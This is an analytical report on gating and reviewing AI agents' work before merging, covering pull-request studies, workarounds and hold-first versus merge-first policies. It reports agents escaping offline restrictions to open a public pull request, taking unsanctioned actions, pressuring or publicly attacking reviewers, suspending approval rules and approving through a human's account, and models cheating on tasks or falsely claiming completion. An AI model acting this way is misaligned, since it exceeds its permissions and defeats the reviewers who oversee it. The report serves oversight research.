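OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a borderline case. An internal model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better way to lower the learning rate, which controls how much the small model changes at each training step. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to open a pull request on GitHub. The internal model followed the contest's instructions, got past restrictions meant to keep it offline and opened a public pull request.

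OpenAI closed the request quickly, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

This was a failure of the staging area rather than agent pressure in the strict sense, because no reviewer came under pressure. But early release can put pressure on reviewers later, because once six other results depend on an artifact, rejecting it creates work for everyone who used it. The method seems to have been good, which is probably why it spread so fast, but a flawed method with an equally impressive result might have spread too.

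### How common agent pressure is

There is no known rate of agent pressure per agent or per submission. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs, but these included actions other than pressure on reviewers. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The results varied by model, with Anthropic's Mythos 5 taking 17 of the actions in 9 of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol taking the other two in one of its 35 runs. AISI writes that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

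Known incidents are also a biased sample. The outage agent, the AISI agent and MJ Rathbun were all refused. When pressure works, the result looks like an ordinary approval, and the reviewer may never mention the pressure. A group that runs its own agents could count the messages the agents send about artifacts awaiting review, then compare approval rates for artifacts with and without such messages.

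### What ordinary pull requests show

Most pull requests from agents involve nothing like these incidents. Researchers have studied how the pull requests' descriptions and the agents' conduct relate to merging, again mainly using the AIDev dataset.

#### Descriptions

*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five agents. It measured the size of each change, the length and layout of its description, and how often the description used polite wording such as "thank" or "happy to".

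| Agent | Typical style | Merged | Median time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Headings and lists; small changes | 82.6% | About 1 minute |
| Cursor | Plain text; polite | 65.2% | 54 minutes |
| Claude Code | Long text; emojis; large changes | 59.0% | 2 hours |
| Devin | Standard titles; many separate commits | 53.8% | 9 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | Long text; blocks of code; large changes | 43.0% | 13 hours |

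Codex had the most structured descriptions, the highest merge rate and the fastest decisions, but this is only a correlation. Codex also made smaller changes, and people may give different agents different tasks. The comparison is in effect between five styles, one per agent, and Watanabe and colleagues did not test whether an agent's better-structured requests merged more often than its others. The median decision on Codex's requests also took only about a minute, which left little time for a description to persuade anyone.

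Politeness had no obvious benefit. Cursor was notably polite but received the highest share of negative comments. Its pull requests were still merged more often than those of three other agents. Watanabe and colleagues note that negative comments often concern presentation rather than the code.

The GitHub guide cites the study *More Code, Less Reuse*, which found that agents' code was more redundant than people's, though reviewers felt better about approving it. This fits the idea that tidy work makes reviewers less careful, but the finding doesn't show how much of the effect came from the description and how much from the code.

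#### Conduct during review

Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, used the same 33,596 requests to estimate which events during review go with merging. Their model adjusts for which agent wrote the change:

- Requests that received at least one review were much likelier to merge. This was the strongest association.
- Larger changes were less likely to merge.
- So were requests with a force push, which overwrites a branch's history and can leave reviewers unsure what changed.
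- The number of commits and the addition of tests showed no significant association.

These results are also correlations, and reviewers may choose to review pull requests that already look promising, so the review itself may not be what gets them merged. The result for commits suggests that activity alone doesn't pressure reviewers into merging, but a commit is not a reminder, and the study didn't measure reminders or requests to third parties.

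Nachuma and Zibran also read 60 requests, half of them merged. In all 30 merged requests, a reviewer gave concrete feedback and the agent revised its work in response. Only two of the rejected requests had such an exchange. The contrast may partly come from how they describe this category of exchange, as revisions that converge towards acceptance.

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read a larger sample and found such exchanges much less often. Of 364 merged requests, 79.1% had no visible feedback loop and no corrections by a reviewer. The samples differ, and this one includes 167 merged requests by Codex, of which 165 had no visible feedback loop or corrections. A reviewer can also approve a change without asking for anything, which would count as a review in one study and as no feedback loop in the other.

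They also examined 353 rejections and found no visible reason for 33.1% of them. Only 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent. Public records therefore often don't show why a reviewer made a decision, let alone whether an agent's description or a private message influenced it.

### Caps on open submissions

A cap limits how many artifacts one person's agents can have awaiting a decision. If n people each have at most k open submissions and reviewers handle s a week, taking the oldest first, the longest wait is about

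nk / s weeks

With 20 people, a cap of six each and 120 reviews a week, nobody waits more than about a week. New work can enter only as old work leaves, so the queue can't grow without limit. The people who run agents also have to choose what to submit, and they are better placed to do this than a timer.

Like a limit on resubmissions, the cap has to apply to the person who runs the agents. It also encourages agents to combine several changes into one large submission, so it needs a size limit. GitHub advises reviewers to ask for a smaller pull request if they can't describe the purpose of the submitted one in one sentence or if it touches more than five unrelated files. A cap defends well against volume and limits repeated attempts, but it does nothing about persuasive descriptions.

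### Fixed description formats

A group can replace free-form descriptions with a form. For a results table, the form might have fields for the exact claim, the inputs, the number of records that went in and came out, how the script treats missing values, and what would prove the claim wrong. When every submission has the same headings, a tidy layout no longer makes one look better than another, and reviewers can see from the empty fields what the agent left out.

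The form would help with the overnight patch only if somebody had thought to include a field for missing values. The agent could also fill in that field wrongly, so software should fill in as many fields as possible from the job's logs. If the form showed 10,000 questions but only 9,500 scored answers, the gap would be hard to overlook. None of the studies of pull requests tested a fixed format.

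### Evidence before the summary

Reviewers could examine the evidence before reading the agent's account of it. For example, the colleague who scores 50 answers by hand would record her results before opening the report. If she has already read that rewording makes no difference, she may be less inclined to question the script when its totals agree with that claim.

GitHub recommends a similar order for code. In its ten-minute routine, the reviewer starts with the list of changed files and then looks for any weakening of the automated checks. Later, the reviewer traces one important piece of logic from input to output and asks for a test that fails on the old code. The advice is sensible, but GitHub sells a coding agent and an automated reviewer, and its guide doesn't report a trial of the routine.

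A reviewer who gets no description of an artifact may waste time working out what it is for. A merge gate could reasonably show her the claim in one sentence, then the evidence, and withhold the agent's argument until she has recorded a first judgement.

A group could test this by planting defects and showing half the reviewers the summary first and the other half the evidence first. If showing the evidence first raised the catch rate from 60% to 75%, the group would need about 150 planted defects in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is two and a half weeks of work for reviewers who handle 120 artifacts a week, so several groups might want to share it.

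### No channel from agent to approver

The strictest response is to stop agents from contacting the people who approve their work. The agent submits its artifact to the gate's software, which assigns a reviewer without telling the agent who the reviewer is. The agent then can't send the reviewer reminders, look for a more lenient one or publish an attack on them.

A complete ban would also prevent useful exchanges. In Nachuma and Zibran's sample, the requests that merged were those where reviewers asked for changes and agents made them. The gate can allow these exchanges by passing on a reviewer's questions and the agent's answers and saving both in the artifact's record. The agent should be able to reply but not start a conversation.

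Closing the direct channel isn't enough if the agent can reach other agents or the public internet. Anthropic leaves the channel between agents open and relies on logs and alerts, so somebody has to notice a problem. AISI is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions as they happen. OpenAI now has a monitor that reviews a model's whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable even when the sequence is not. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity.

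A research group can impose such limits on its own agents, but an open-source project can't control the machines that strangers' agents run on. Matplotlib's maintainers could close MJ Rathbun's request but couldn't stop the agent from publishing a blog. For a group's own agents, I expect the restricted channel to do more than the other three measures, since it also covers requests to third parties and public attacks.

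It does not cover the researcher who prompted the agent, who can still ask the reviewer in person for a quick approval.

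## Human workarounds and relaxed rules

A workaround lets people use or merge an artifact without the required review. For example, a researcher could merge the overnight patch with administrator rights, or paste the 80% into tomorrow's slides without submitting the table. Asking a colleague for a quick approval is not a workaround, because the artifact still goes through the gate.

A workaround differs from both careless approval and an openly changed rule. If the colleague glances at the patch and clicks "approve", the group has followed its rule in form, because an eligible person did approve. If the group decides in writing that patches to the scoring script need no second reader, the decision may be unwise, but everyone knows that these patches may be merged without one, whereas after a workaround people still believe that a second person has checked the work.

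### Six ways round the gate

| Workaround | What might happen to the overnight artifacts |
|---|---|
| Merging without review | The researcher switches off the approval requirement, merges the patch and switches it back on |
| Approving one's own agent's work | The agent submits the patch from its own account, and she approves it from hers as if she were a second party |
| Standing exemption | The group once exempted a program that refreshes its datasets every night; she runs the agent under that program's account, and the cleaned questions merge unread |
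| Routine emergency override | She overrides the gate before a paper deadline, then again the next week because it worked |
| Classing a change as low risk | She labels the patch "small fix to an internal script", which needs no second approval |
| Copying a held result | She puts "rewording makes no difference" into a slide, or into the prompt for the next agent |

Not all of these workarounds involve bad faith. The patch is a small fix to an internal script, and she may believe the label. The last workaround is the hardest to detect because the report never leaves the staging area. The gate's records show it still waiting for review, while the next experiment already relies on its conclusion.

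### A gate at a small company

The most detailed evidence comes from Bashi AI, a London start-up that builds credit-analysis software. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) compares the company's GitHub records with saved transcripts of its coding agents' sessions. Manji is the company's technical lead and directed most of the agents himself. The company was preparing for a security audit and wanted to show that a second person had approved every change.

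From 3 October 2026, all 263 merges into its main branch, excluding routine bot updates, had passed the required test and had an approval from an account other than the author's. But 71 of them (27%) had only approvals that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the change itself also showed signs of an agent's work.

Manji had set the agents up to work this way. He made some of the decisions himself and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which were which. The 71 merges therefore can't be counted as 71 missing reviews. They might include workarounds, careless approvals and proper decisions that an agent passed on, and nobody can now tell them apart.

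#### An emergency that became a routine

In the days before 3 October, overriding the approval rule became routine. On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. The next day the company recorded an emergency change while it fixed a security problem. From then on a script lifted the rule before each merge and restored it afterwards, and this step soon became part of the ordinary merge script.

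From 28 September to 2 October, 17 of the 57 merges into protected branches lacked the evidence that the rule required. Reviewers later approved 13 of the 17 but never approved the other four. Agents made every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts. They were able to do so because the account they used to submit approvals could also suspend the rule.

#### Gaps in the rule's reach

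On 14 October an agent merged seven pull requests into working branches in 58 seconds. Six of them no longer had a valid approval, and their tests hadn't started. This didn't break any rules, because the gate covered only the main and production branches, and the combined change got a fresh approval before it reached main. That approval covered 1,325 changed lines in 56 files, and it's impossible to tell from the record whether the engineer read the combined change as closely as the individual pull requests.

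Another gap arose without an agent, when one of the engineers approved two changes on the condition that somebody first fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the fix. A reviewer at a research group who wants someone to check the blanks in the overnight report should request changes rather than approve it on that condition.

This evidence comes from one company with three engineers, and Manji chose which incidents to describe. It is still more informative than the larger studies, which record the account used but not whether a person or an agent was using it. For example, *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung, 2026) classified 29,585 pull requests by who started and who approved them, and found that people almost always kept the authority to merge. At Bashi AI, Manji's account made 317 merges while the team worked under the rule,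 but an agent issued the command for at least 262 of them.

### How many merges skip review

According to Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026*, 31.3% more pull requests now merge without any review. This widely quoted figure is based on data from 22,000 developers at customers of Faros, which sells software that measures engineering teams.

The 31.3% figure is a relative change. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters in which the fewest people used AI tools with the two in which the most did. If 10% of a team's merges previously went unreviewed, a 31.3% rise would bring that to about 13%, not 41%. It is also unclear whether the figure refers to the number of unreviewed merges or their share of all merges. Merges per developer rose by 16.2% between the same periods, so if Faros counted unreviewed merges per developer, their share rose by only about 13%.

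The high-adoption quarters are mostly the later ones, so the comparison also reflects anything else that changed over the two years. Faros also found that agents opened fewer than 1% of pull requests on their own, so the comparison describes what happens to review when people use AI tools, not how often agents' independent work is merged unread.

Researchers have counted agents' pull requests more directly, mostly on public GitHub projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) used the AIDev dataset. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* includes an analysis of how review changed over time, and the website Amplifying publishes monthly samples.

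| Source | Pull requests counted | Share without review |
|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | 33,596 by agents, merged or not | 61.4% had no review of any kind |
| Duma and colleagues | 9,616 by agents, in projects that also had human-written ones in the sample | 28.9% had no review of any kind; 34.5% for the human-written ones |
| *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* | Merged, by agents | No human review for over 50% in mid-2025, falling towards 14% by early 2026 |
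| Amplifying | 230 merged, by agents, May–June 2026 | 44.3% had no human reviewer |
| Amplifying | 268 merged, by agents, July–August 2026 | 54.5% had no human reviewer |

The first two rows show how much the review rate depends on which projects are counted. Across all projects, most agents' requests got no review. In projects with both agents' and people's requests, the agents' were slightly more likely to get one. Many of those reviews came from other software, but the counts by Duma and colleagues imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the human-written ones. But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written requests.

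The last three rows give different figures for 2026, even though both sources count merged requests. The sources sample different projects and may identify agents differently. Amplifying's samples are also small, so chance could explain much of the ten-point rise between its two periods. For merged agent requests in 2026, any figure from one in seven to one in two is defensible.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that the developer who had invoked the agent was the only reviewer for 40.1% of agents' requests. The comparable figure for human-written requests was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

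#### Agents that nobody declares

All these counts depend on recognizing an agent's work. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) looked at files that configure servers and networks, and identified 27,842 "silent" agent pull requests, which did not disclose the agent, and 10,779 that did. If that ratio is typical, a count based on disclosure would miss nearly three-quarters of agents' pull requests.

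People may have a reason not to disclose that they used an agent. Within the same project, after adjusting for size and date, requests that disclosed an agent's involvement were merged 10.4 percentage points less often than human-written ones, while requests that didn't disclose it were merged only 4.0 points less often. The requests may differ in quality, so this doesn't prove that reviewers penalize disclosure. But a group that reviews agents' work more strictly gives its members an incentive to submit that work as their own. It should therefore fill in the author field from the job's logs.

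None of these studies covers the copying of held results into slides or prompts, which leaves no pull request to count.

### Barcode checks in hospitals

Hospitals have studied workarounds to a software-enforced check for much longer. Before giving a drug, a nurse scans the barcodes on the package and the patient's wristband, and the software confirms that the patient, drug, dose, route and time are correct.

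*Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (Koppel et al., 2008) documents 15 types of workaround to this check and 31 causes. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on a computer cart and scanned those instead of the wristbands. Others scanned drugs for several patients in advance and carried them round together. When a nurse scans a copied barcode, the software confirms a match and saves a complete record, but nobody has checked the patient's identity. An AI agent that gives approval through a person's account also leaves a complete record of a check that the person didn't make.

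The causes of workarounds were often practical. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of interview and observation studies, lists drugs and wristbands without a working barcode, poor network connections, inflexible software and interruptions. If a patient needs a drug immediately and the scanner can't read the wristband, the nurse has to get round the check. Once she has found a quick way to do that, she can also use it when the scanner works.

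People can work around a check simply because it takes too long. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings* counts skipping the wristband check for this reason as a workaround. It also describes a study in which nurses avoided reporting errors by redefining what counted as an error. The research equivalent is to relabel the scoring patch as low risk, so that the unchanged rule no longer applies to it.

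A common definition of workarounds in this literature is "informal temporary practices for handling exceptions to normal workflow". Merge gates need a broader definition, because a workaround such as the script at Bashi AI can become permanent within days. The hospital studies also suggest measuring workarounds by observation. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* used disguised observation at four Dutch hospitals, which hides from staff what the observers are recording. A research group that only asks its members whether they bypass the gate will probably undercount workarounds.

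Researchers have less excuse for a workaround than nurses do, because a patient may suffer from a delay, while a results table can usually wait a day. Researchers also get less warning when a workaround goes wrong, since a wrong drug may show its effects within hours but a wrong finding can go unnoticed for years.

### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" for the way a group comes to accept a departure from its own standard as normal. Her main case, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), was Challenger, the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. On earlier flights, rubber seals in the booster rockets had shown damage that the design didn't allow for. Engineers and managers analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable. They took the next shuttle's safe return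 as support for that judgement, then accepted somewhat worse damage on the same grounds.

Vaughan argued that people mostly followed the official procedures and that each decision looked reasonable given the one before. Only someone who compared the latest decision with the original standard could see the deviance. Her account disputed the usual explanation, that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule.

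Bypassing a gate can create the same kind of false reassurance. Suppose 5% of unreviewed artifacts are defective, and one defect in ten causes a problem that anyone notices. Each bypass then has a 0.5% chance of causing a noticed problem, so a group can bypass the gate 20 times with a 90% chance of noticing nothing, even though an average of one of those 20 artifacts will be defective. The group will feel that it has tested the shortcut, but 20 merges without a noticed problem are almost no evidence that the shortcut is safe.

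### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic publicly loosened its approval rules over 2026. When it released its reviewing agents to customers on 9 March, it said they would not approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". An August copy of Anthropic's customer course *AI in the PR review loop* calls for a setting that requires approval from a code owner, the person responsible for the part of the code being changed. By mid-October the Claude Code team was merging low-risk changes without any human approval, and in late November Claude Ship gave customers an agent that can approve changes itself.

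The March statement was about Code Review, and it was still true of that product in October. @IT reports that Code Review still produced only findings, while the owners of Anthropic's own repositories could decide which low-risk changes needed no approval. The company had reduced what needed a human decision without reversing its statement about who makes those decisions. It's unclear when the internal practice began, so the public dates may not show when anything changed.

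The same can happen without any change to a rule's wording. Since September, teams have been able to let GitHub's Copilot submit approvals that count towards the number a repository requires, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default, but if an administrator turns it on, a pull request can meet a "one approval required" rule without a person reviewing it.

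#### The reasons

The Claude Code team argues that nobody can read every line at its current volume, and that human attention is scarce, including the time people spend reviewing code and repairing bad code. It thinks asking what could go wrong and which check should catch it is more useful than asking whether a person read the code. It also invests in undoing mistakes quickly. @IT reports that from June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%.

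Anthropic relaxed a second rule on similar grounds. Its security staff used to review every new project before launch. Clinton writes that once they trusted Claude's risk ratings, they let teams approve their own projects if Claude rated the risk low enough. He adds that an early design review matters less now that a team can build several prototypes in hours, because a late correction takes less work than it used to.

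Anthropic has also compared people with software on a related task, checking commands in Claude Code, which used to ask users to approve them individually. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in a test with 1,053 paid participants, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and an automated check caught 89%. If a human approval catches so little, removing it loses little protection. But the participants were answering a stream of prompts during a coding session, which is not much like a colleague reading a patch or a results table.

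#### Revision or erosion

To judge whether this was careful revision or erosion, an outsider can look at what the team measured, whether the result could have counted against the change, and whether anything would make the team tighten the rule again. Asking the people involved can't settle the question because, on Vaughan's account, they would sincerely describe erosion as revision.

The Claude Code team does fairly well on this. It has written tiers, and it watches reverts and incidents for signs that it has only moved human work from review to repair. But approvals don't yet tighten automatically when reverts rise. Code review has also spread knowledge of the code among the team. No member has a complete picture of Claude Code, and the team sees no need for one, because Claude can write an explanation of any part in minutes.

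The revert figures are weaker than they look. They are the company's own, and nobody has independently checked them, as The Tech Portal points out. A falling share can also come from a change in the mix. In this invented example, the revert rate within each category stays exactly the same:

| | Low-risk changes (1% reverted) | Other changes (5% reverted) | Total reverts | Share reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
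| June | 500 | 500 | 30 | 3% |
| September | 1,500 | 500 | 40 | 2% |

The share of merged changes that are reverted could fall by a third because the team merges more easy changes, even if the number of reverts rises. Separate figures for each tier would show whether this happened. Without them, the published record suggests that the team revised the rule deliberately rather than letting it drift, but it doesn't show that the new rule is as safe as the old one. A research group has less reason to adopt the new rule, since it can't count on anyone noticing that a merged finding is wrong.

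### Remedies

#### Logged overrides with a later review

A gate needs an official way to override it in an emergency, or people will find their own ways around it. The usual compromise is to let a named person override the gate, log the reason and have someone review the artifact afterwards. At Bashi AI, four of the 17 exceptions never got that review. The software should therefore set a review deadline of, say, two days. If nobody has approved the artifact by then, it should go back to the staging area, and the software should flag everything that used it in the meantime.

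Agents shouldn't write the log. At Bashi AI, agents helped keep the log, and on 1 October it wrongly listed four merges as having passed their tests because a script had read the wrong status. The gate's software can instead log overrides and every change to its own settings directly.

#### Published bypass rates

Workarounds also lead a group to overestimate how well its gate works. If the gate catches a share c of the defects submitted to it, and a share b of artifacts bypasses it, the group catches only c(1 − b) of all defects, assuming artifacts that bypass the gate are defective as often as the rest. With 50 defective artifacts, a catch rate of 80% and no bypasses, 10 escape. If 30% of artifacts bypass the gate, 22 escape.

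A group can calculate its bypass rate from records it already has. Manji checked whether each merged version had a valid approval and a passing test before the merge. This took about a thousand automated queries for 786 pull requests, so a group could run the check every week. It should calculate a separate rate for each branch or other destination, since one overall rate can hide an unguarded route.

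The rate can still mislead. By this measure, Bashi AI had no bypasses of its main branch after 3 October, yet for 27% of merges nobody can say whether a person made the decision. Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from a list of people. Three days after the study ended, the company had done neither. Publishing the rate also pressures people to relabel bypasses, as the nurses did with errors.

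#### Seeded defects

Groups can plant defects to measure how closely reviewers look, but this can't measure workarounds if every defect goes through the gate. A group could adapt the method by putting a distinctive but harmless detail in a held table, such as an unusual column label, and searching slides, prompts and new reports for it. This would detect copying that leaves no other trace, but it would miss anyone who retypes a single number. The group should tell its members about the practice, because otherwise they may stop sharing drafts.

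#### Protected rules for risk classes

If the author of a change can choose its risk class, she can choose how much review it gets. *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore* describes how one company guards against this while letting an AI reviewer approve low-risk changes. The script that identifies high-risk changes is itself classed as high risk, so changing it requires approval from a person other than the author. Software labels each change with the kind of approval it received, and the team reviews the labels every week.

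This protects the definition of each risk class but not how it is applied. If the class depends on how much other work uses a file, software can assign it by counting those uses instead of relying on the author's label. A group can then have someone reclassify a random sample of low-risk artifacts without seeing the original class. It also has to prevent agents' accounts from changing the gate's settings, or an agent could suspend the rule.

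#### A gate that people will use

Most of the hospital workarounds began with a check that was slow or didn't work. Some delays at a merge gate are also pointless. GitHub cancelled 106 approvals at Bashi AI because the change had been edited or updated after approval, 29 of them because the latest main version had been merged into the branch. One engineer said that approving an unchanged patch again took almost no effort and added little. If a gate voided approvals only when the artifact or a recorded input changed, people would have fewer meaningless approvals to give and would be less likely to approve out of habit.

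People also need a permitted way to do what they would otherwise do secretly. If the researcher has a group meeting tomorrow and review takes a week, she will probably show the unreviewed 80% result anyway. The group could let her show it with "not reviewed" printed on the chart, as long as nobody plans work around it yet. It could also keep an hour of a colleague's time free each day for urgent requests, enough to score 50 answers by hand.

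## Holding first compared with merging first and reverting

The researcher who wants to show her 80% tomorrow might ask why the group holds results back at all. It could merge the overnight artifacts at once, let people use them, and undo the merge if somebody finds a mistake. Holding first is the better policy only if five premises are true:

1. Some unvetted artifacts are defective.
2. Removing a defective artifact costs more after it merges than before.
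3. Review finds enough of the defects.
4. The delay costs less than the harm it prevents.
5. The boundary around the staging area holds in practice.

### The break-even rule

The first four premises fit into one inequality. Let d be the share of artifacts that are defective, c the share of defects that review catches, L the extra cost of removing a defective artifact after the merge, and D the cost of delaying one artifact. Holding pays when

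d × c × L > D

Suppose 5% of artifacts are defective, review catches 80% of them, and late removal takes 40 hours more work than early removal. Holding then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 40 = 1.6 hours per artifact, so it is worthwhile if the delay wastes less time than that. These numbers are illustrative. A group would have to estimate its own, and the extra work of late removal is probably the hardest to estimate.

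D is the loss caused by the wait, not the length of the wait. A report that nobody needs for a month can wait a week without any loss, while ten people who need a patch may lose ten hours in total if it is held for one hour.

The rule assumes that reviewers do the same work under both policies, either before the merge or soon after. If the alternative is no review, the reviewers' time counts against holding. At 20 minutes of review per artifact, holding is better only if the delay wastes less than about 1.3 hours. Losing the value of sound artifacts that reviewers wrongly stop lowers this limit further.

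### Testing the premises

#### Some unvetted artifacts are defective

The defect rate of AI agents may be too low to justify a gate. If the delay wastes half an hour and the other numbers stay the same, holding is worthwhile only when more than about 1.6% of artifacts are defective. A careful agent might produce fewer defects than that. Mergify, which sells merge queues, reports that AI-assisted pull requests broke the main branch about half as often as others.

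That figure counts only changes that visibly break the main branch, and the overnight patch broke nothing. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites more worrying results from tests by the models' own developers. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. These tests provoke failure, so the percentages aren't defect rates for ordinary work. But a research question can also have no good answer, and the person asking it may not know that.

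#### Removal costs more after the merge

The best argument for merging first is probably that agents could make late removal quick. One agent might undo the scoring patch, recompute every score and correct the tables overnight. If L falls from 40 hours to 4, holding is worthwhile only if the delay wastes less than ten minutes.

L grows for as long as the defect goes unnoticed. Suppose the work that depends on an artifact grows by 10% a day. It nearly doubles in a week, and after 30 days it is about 17 times as large (1.1³⁰). If removal time grows in proportion, a job that would have taken 4 hours at the start takes about 70. The 10% is also illustrative, and no artifact's use grows at that rate for long.

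The speed of discovery therefore matters as much as the cost of repair. If somebody notices the defect with probability p each day, and dependent work grows by a factor g each day, the average amount at discovery, as a multiple of the original amount, is

pg / [1 − (1 − p)g]

This holds only if (1 − p)g is less than 1. With g = 1.1 it gives:

| Chance of discovery each day | Average time to discovery | Average dependent work at discovery |
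|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 days | 1.2 times the original |
| 20% | 5 days | 1.8 times |
| 10% | 10 days | 11 times |
| 9% or less | 11 days or more | No finite average |

In the last row, the few defects that go unnoticed for months outweigh all the others. Merging first is a tolerable risk for a team that usually hears of a bad change within two days, but not for a group that takes a month to discover a wrong finding.

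#### Review finds enough of the defects

Holding an artifact does little good if reviewers barely read it. When Anthropic introduced its AI reviewer in March, it said that developers were stretched thin and that many pull requests got "skims rather than deep reads". Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, says that an agent can write 500 lines in five seconds, while a person needs half an hour of concentration to review them. It expects overloaded reviewers to approve without reading or to quibble about style. If the catch rate falls to 20%, holding saves only 0.4 hours per artifact.

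Merging first also has an advantage here, because users notice some defects that reviewers miss, and holding the work delays finding them. This advantage is much smaller for a results table than for product code, since colleagues who copy a number rarely recompute it.

A group can also raise the catch rate without asking people to read more. Base Power Company's *Merge, Don't Queue* describes an engineering team in which no person comprehensively reviews the 200 pull requests it handles each week. The team uses AI reviewers and runs its end-to-end tests before the merge, whereas many teams run them at night or before a release. This is still holding first, because a change must pass these tests before it merges. For research, this approach works only as well as the tests.

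#### Delay costs less than the harm it prevents

A day's wait delays more work when agents are faster, because an agent could have run dozens of follow-up experiments in that time. The agent that produced the artifact may also have finished by the time a reviewer has a question for it.

Much of the follow-up work can continue in the staging area, though, since held work may depend on other held work. If reviewers reject the first artifact, everything built on it is removed too, but nothing in the trusted line has relied on any of it.

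Teams can also shorten the wait without removing the gate. The Claude Code team changed its rules for repeat reviews because its AI reviewer kept finding old bugs in later rounds. According to @IT, the share of internal pull requests that passed after one round of review and repair then rose from 65% to 78%, and the average number of reviews before a pass fell from 2.08 to 1.32.

#### The boundary holds in practice

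People bypass gates and copy held results, so a group may have the delay without the protection. An artifact that skips the gate gets neither, so it counts on neither side of the rule. A held result that somebody copies into a slide still waits for review, but any mistake in it spreads anyway.

If people use 30% of held results this way, and the leaks are random, holding saves 1.12 hours per artifact instead of 1.6. That would change the decision only for a group near the break-even point. The leaks are probably not random, because people most want to copy the results that will have the most other work built on them. The saving would then fall by more than 30%.

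### The case for merging first

Supporters of merging first see human approval before every merge as a habit from when people wrote every line. They would run tests after the merge, release changes to a few users at a time, and revert quickly when something breaks. Thoughtworks doesn't go that far, but it wants engineers to stop acting as gatekeepers and focus on automated limits on what agents can build. It also wants tests written before the code, to guide what the agent writes.

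The programmer Steve Yegge uses the purest version, which Danjou describes in *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing*. Yegge runs about 40 agents around the clock on an online game. They produce roughly 175 commits a day, but each build takes about half an hour, so running one build at a time allows only about 48 builds a day.

At first, Yegge tested commits in batches of ten, but one bad commit made the whole batch fail. If each commit had a 5% chance of failing, only 60% of batches would pass, and tracing each failure would take more half-hour builds. His queue grew to 166. Now he merges 120 to 150 commits at once and sends agents to repair whatever breaks.

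Danjou sells merge queues and tells readers to discount his view accordingly. He accepts the arithmetic but objects that the mass merge discards the information that makes failures easy to repair. Before the merge, each failure belongs to a change whose agent had a goal and a plan. Afterwards, those agents have finished, and others have to work out what 150 changes were meant to do. He wants the queue to return each failure to the agent responsible, though he admits that no merge queue does this today. In *Merge queues built for humans*, he also argues that a queue that takes one change at a time is a toy version of what agents need.

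Yegge is the only person working on his game, so a broken main branch affects nobody else. Danjou points out that this changes as soon as a second team depends on that branch. A research group's trusted line exists for other people to use, so if the group adopted Yegge's method, breakages would affect them too.

#### Anthropic's two repositories

Anthropic's policy varies by repository. In its monorepo, where a merge queue could not keep up, it tests changes after merging them, and @IT reports that Claude quickly fixes the resulting conflicts. Claude Code has its own repository, as Wang explains, and that team still holds every change until the tests and AI reviews pass.

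The Claude Code team's summer figures show more than twice as many merges and a drop of over 40% in the share reverted. They come from the repository with the gate, so they support replacing some human review with machine review before the merge, not merging first. When Anthropic repeated them at the launch of Claude Ship, it described Claude's review as "one layer of a broader process", according to ITPro. @IT's account of the monorepo gives no revert rate, so it doesn't show how well testing after the merge works there.

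Anthropic's engineers also keep a stricter rule for Scion, the version control system the monorepo runs on. Second Thoughts quotes them as saying they still review every change request to it, although they look at the intent of the change and don't read every line.

Other teams have had worse results with the same tool. *2× throughput, 2× failure rate* (Kirilov, 2026) covers 20 months at a small team that adopted Claude Code. Merged work per engineer rose from 6.8 to 13.9 pull requests a month, and production broke about twice as often. The team also grew from one engineer to as many as 11, which could cause failures by itself. In Mergify's data, how often the main branch breaks varies 16-fold depending on team size.

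### What a revert rate misses

The Claude Code team's percentages give little information about the total amount of repair work. If merges had exactly doubled and the reverted share had fallen by exactly 40%, reverts would still have risen by 20%.

A team can also deal with a bad change by turning off the switch that controls a new feature, or by merging a correction on top ("fixing forward"), and neither necessarily counts as a revert. As agents get quicker at writing corrections, a team may correct more and revert less, so the share of changes reverted would fall even if as many were defective as before.

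Changes that other code depends on are the hardest to revert, so a team is especially likely to fix them instead. The revert rate may therefore leave out many of the most harmful mistakes. The Claude Code team also tracks incidents, which should reveal some of them.

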